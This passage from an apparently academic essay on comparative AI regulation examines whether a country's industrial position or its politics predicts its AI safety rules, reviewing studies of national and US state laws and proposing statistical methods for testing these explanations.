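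*Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) describes how the database's staff also tagged every provision in 11 AI rulebooks from North and South America, the European Union, China and South Korea. They used more than 70 types of requirement and matched each type to one of five principles agreed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

About 20 per cent of the requirements concerned safety, both in jurisdictions that built frontier models and in those that bought them. Jurisdictions differed more in their other requirements. More than 40 per cent of the EU AI Act's requirements concerned accountability, and more than 30 per cent of China's concerned fairness.

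The similar shares for safety suggest that a country's industrial position has little effect on how much of its rulebook deals with safety. But a share does not measure strictness, because 20 per cent could consist of recommendations in one country and duties backed by large fines in another.

Schwab and colleagues record the legal force of provisions, which makes their data more useful here. None of their 20 jurisdictions has a frontier developer, so by that measure they are all in roughly the same position. Sixteen have provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. But none of the 17 jurisdictions outside the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models. South Korea does legally require them to assess and reduce risks.

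It is therefore normal for a country that mainly buys AI to have no binding evaluation duty. The industrial explanation can account for this only if most of these governments fear that developers would leave. That is plausible for Switzerland or Chile, but less so for India, which has many more people than the Union, although Indians spend less. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for AI providers. Developers would lose relatively little by leaving either market, so these laws would count against the withdrawal argument if they passed in their present form.

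Schwab and colleagues used a non-random sample of jurisdictions, chosen partly for regional spread and partly for the languages their team could read. They also left out the United States and China, so the data cannot show whether developer countries regulate differently from the rest.

### Laws in the American states

The closest thing to a statistical test of enacted AI rules is a study of the 50 American states. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, covers 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. It uses an event-history model, which estimates how likely a state is to adopt a law in a given year from its characteristics that year.

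States with high unemployment were less likely to adopt AI laws. In the main model, each extra percentage point of unemployment cut the odds of adoption by about 65 per cent. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoided AI bills when voters were worried about jobs. States with larger economies and states where Democrats controlled the whole government were more likely to adopt them, but the evidence for both was weaker (p < 0.10).

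The model includes no measure of the AI industry. The nearest substitute is economic size, since California and Texas are both large economies and centres of AI. If economic size is a reasonable substitute, the result is the opposite of the forecast that states with more AI companies regulate less. But many of the laws only set up committees or promoted AI, so adopting one did not necessarily burden anyone.

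The estimates are also very uncertain. The model has 15 explanatory variables and at most 27 adoptions, or fewer than two per variable, while a common rule of thumb is about ten. The estimated odds of adoption are about nine times higher under Democratic control, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 0.8 to about 100, which includes both a slight reduction in the odds and a very large increase.

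Parinandi and colleagues also analysed more than 1,700 individual votes in state legislatures. Liberals and Democrats were more likely to support AI bills that protected consumers, but support for bills that promoted economic development followed no clear party pattern. A test that combined both kinds of bill would hide this difference.

More recent work also finds that politics matters. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, studied 385 AI bills using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. States introduced many AI bills if they leaned Democratic and had younger populations, or if they had high incomes and a Democratic governor. California fits both descriptions, but so do Maryland and New Jersey, which have no comparable AI industry.

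Party may matter less once a bill has been introduced. A separate study of more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2024 found that a bill was much more likely to pass if it had many supporters and its sponsor was aligned with the governor. The sponsor's party made little difference.

None of these studies counts a state's AI companies or their employees. Researchers could add such a measure, but it would mostly separate California from the other 49 states.

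### How much seven cases can show

No published study appears to have tested across countries whether industry size, democracy and income predict the AI rules that governments enact. *The politics of AI governance*, a research project at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, studies why governments differ in how far they turn broad principles into concrete commitments, but its description includes no results yet. For now, the evidence on enacted rules consists mostly of case comparisons like those of the seven jurisdictions.

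Chance alone can make a theory look good in such a small group. Suppose three of seven jurisdictions place binding duties on developers, and a theory names three jurisdictions that should. There are 35 ways to choose three from seven. The number of ways to get exactly k right is

C(3, k) × C(4, 3 − k)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. For k = 2 this gives 3 × 4 = 12, and for k = 3 it gives 1. Someone who picked three names out of a hat would therefore get at least two right in 13 cases out of 35, or 37 per cent of the time, and all three right in 1 case out of 35, or about 3 per cent. Only a perfect result would pass the usual 5 per cent test for statistical significance.

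Two of the seven, the European Union and South Korea, have binding duties on catastrophic risk. The industrial explanation clearly predicted such duties for the Union and Taiwan, so it was right about one of the two. Two names picked at random from the seven would include at least one correct answer in 11 of 21 cases, slightly more than half the time.

Testing several kinds of rule makes a lucky success more likely. If a theory has a 37 per cent chance of looking good on one kind of rule by luck, it has a 75 per cent chance of looking good on at least one of three, assuming the three are independent. Reporting only the best result could make almost any theory look successful.

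### How to test the explanations properly

A better test would cover many more jurisdictions and follow each over time. Each observation would be one jurisdiction in one year, described by all its AI rules in force at the end of that year. Prabhakar and colleagues similarly recommend recording each country's whole portfolio of policies as it stood on a stated date. The European Union should count once, because one AI Act covers all its members.

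#### Coding the rules

Researchers would have to record what each rule requires and of whom, because counting laws can mislead. *Lawful but Awful* (2025) charts when countries passed their first law on online misinformation. The United States appears among the early adopters because of a 1996 law that mainly limited internet platforms' liability for what users post. A count of AI laws could similarly include a statute that shields developers as if it restricted them.

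Researchers should score catastrophic-risk duties, content duties, rules on open weights and liability rules separately. For each rule, they should record its legal force, the companies it covers, the largest penalty and whether the government enforces it. Like Schwab and colleagues, they should also record when a thorough search finds no rule, to distinguish governments without a duty from those nobody has examined.

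Whether the industrial explanation holds for South Korea depends on how researchers measure safety provisions. It fails if they record only whether a duty is binding, but succeeds if they record the maximum fine, because the Korean fine is much smaller than the European Union's. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts equally, South Korea is about halfway between Japan and the European Union. Researchers therefore need to choose the scale before they see the results.

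The people who code the rules should not know the theory's prediction for each country. Two people should code each rule separately, and the published results should include how often they disagreed.

#### Measuring industrial position

Existing indices of AI capacity are unsuitable for testing whether industrial strategy predicts safety provisions. A comparison of several found that they agree so closely that they seem to measure one underlying quality, which also correlates with good governance and diplomatic capacity. If countries with high scores had stricter rules, the cause could be their industry or their more capable governments.

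Separate measures for model developers and chip makers would be better. For model developers, researchers could use the number of notable models built by domestic companies and how far the best one trails the frontier. For chip makers, they could use income from chips, memory and chip-making equipment as a share of the economy.

Adopters are harder to measure, because rates of AI use mostly reflect wealth. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) finds that AI use rises with GDP per person. Its data suggested that use levelled off at 25 to 40 per cent of people, but by early 2026 more than 40 per cent of people in France and the United Kingdom were using AI.

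*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) tests whether a country's exposure to AI, estimated from the kinds of work its people do, predicts how much they use AI. Exposure predicts use well on its own, but it adds almost nothing once the model includes income and the share of white-collar jobs. In the version based on Microsoft's data, the coefficient on exposure falls from about 204 to about −12, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

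The industrial explanation is about dependence on foreign suppliers, so the share of a country's AI use that relies on foreign models would be a better measure. Few governments collect that figure, and companies have little reason to publish it. Researchers might have to estimate it from app downloads and cloud contracts, which would miss models that people run on their own computers.

Industrial strategy needs its own measure, such as public spending on chips and computing as a share of the economy. Rules that keep data inside a country are a poor measure because they probably reflect privacy, security and state control as well as support for industry. Stanford HAI counts 71 such rules in sub-Saharan Africa by 2024, almost as many as the 77 in East Asia and the Pacific, where the chip and AI industries are far larger. Counting these rules as strategy would also be circular, since they are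 themselves regulations.

#### Comparing the same country over time

The earlier formula for changes in strictness extends naturally to many countries. For jurisdiction i in year t,

Rᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + αPᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γXᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + error

R is the strictness of the rules, P is industrial position and X is politics. The constant aᵢ captures everything about a jurisdiction that stays the same over time, including most of its legal tradition, and bₜ captures events that affect every government in a given year, such as ChatGPT's release. If P measures the strength of domestic model developers, the industrial explanation predicts a negative α for catastrophic-risk duties.

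Because aᵢ absorbs legal tradition, we cannot use this model to estimate how much tradition matters. That would require a second comparison, such as whether countries with strict product-safety laws in 2015 later adopted strict AI rules. Those laws cannot be a response to the companies that came to dominate AI in the 2020s, although older industrial interests may have shaped them.

The effects of democracy and public opinion on AI regulation would be difficult to separate in a statistical model. Kiss (2025) finds that people in more democratic countries trust and accept AI less, even after accounting for AI literacy and population characteristics. If democracies regulate AI more strictly, the reason may be their voters' distrust or their courts and free press. If democracy affects regulation partly through public opinion, controlling for opinion would understate democracy's total effect.

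Researchers should measure position and politics in the year before each rule, as the formula does, but for long negotiations even that is too late. The relevant date for the EU AI Act might be 2021, when the Commission proposed it, or 2023, when legislators settled the duties on general-purpose models. Mistral, which was lobbying in 2023, did not exist in 2021. A careful study would therefore record the proposal, the main amendments and the final vote separately.

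#### Too few developers

A worldwide sample would still contain very few model developers. Suppose researchers studied 60 jurisdictions, seven of which had a model good enough for Microsoft's ranking. Suppose also that none of the seven had binding duties on frontier developers, while 16 of the other 53 did. This would be the strongest possible result for the forecast that developers get light rules. Yet if the 16 binding laws had fallen on the 60 jurisdictions at random, the chance that all would miss those seven is

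(44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40 × 39 × 38) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55 × 54) ≈ 10 per cent

Even a perfect pattern at one date would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The actual pattern is not perfect, because France and South Korea are on Microsoft's list and have binding duties.

Studying several kinds of rule in each jurisdiction helps, but less than the raw numbers suggest, because one government's rules resemble each other. If m is the number of rules per jurisdiction and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them, N observations are worth about

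N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Sixty jurisdictions with three kinds of rule give 180 observations. With a correlation of 0.5, these are worth about 90. Copying between governments would reduce the number further.

Comparisons within a single law may therefore be more informative than comparisons across more countries. Most AI statutes contain some duties that mainly burden home companies and others that mainly burden foreign ones, as the EU's high-risk and general-purpose rules do. Researchers could estimate the share of each duty's cost that falls on home companies (d in the illustrative model) and check whether legislators soften or delay duties with a high d more often. Both kinds of duty come from the same legislature in the same year, so differences in wealth, legal tradition and party control cannot explain the result. Missing technical standards or stronger public pressure on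 one subject could still explain it, as the EU's delay of its high-risk rules showed.

Taiwan's coming liability rules and South Korea's treatment of its first model above 10²⁶ operations will also provide new tests. Supporters of each explanation could publish their forecasts and the coding rules for judging them now, so that nobody could later adjust a theory to fit laws that had already passed.
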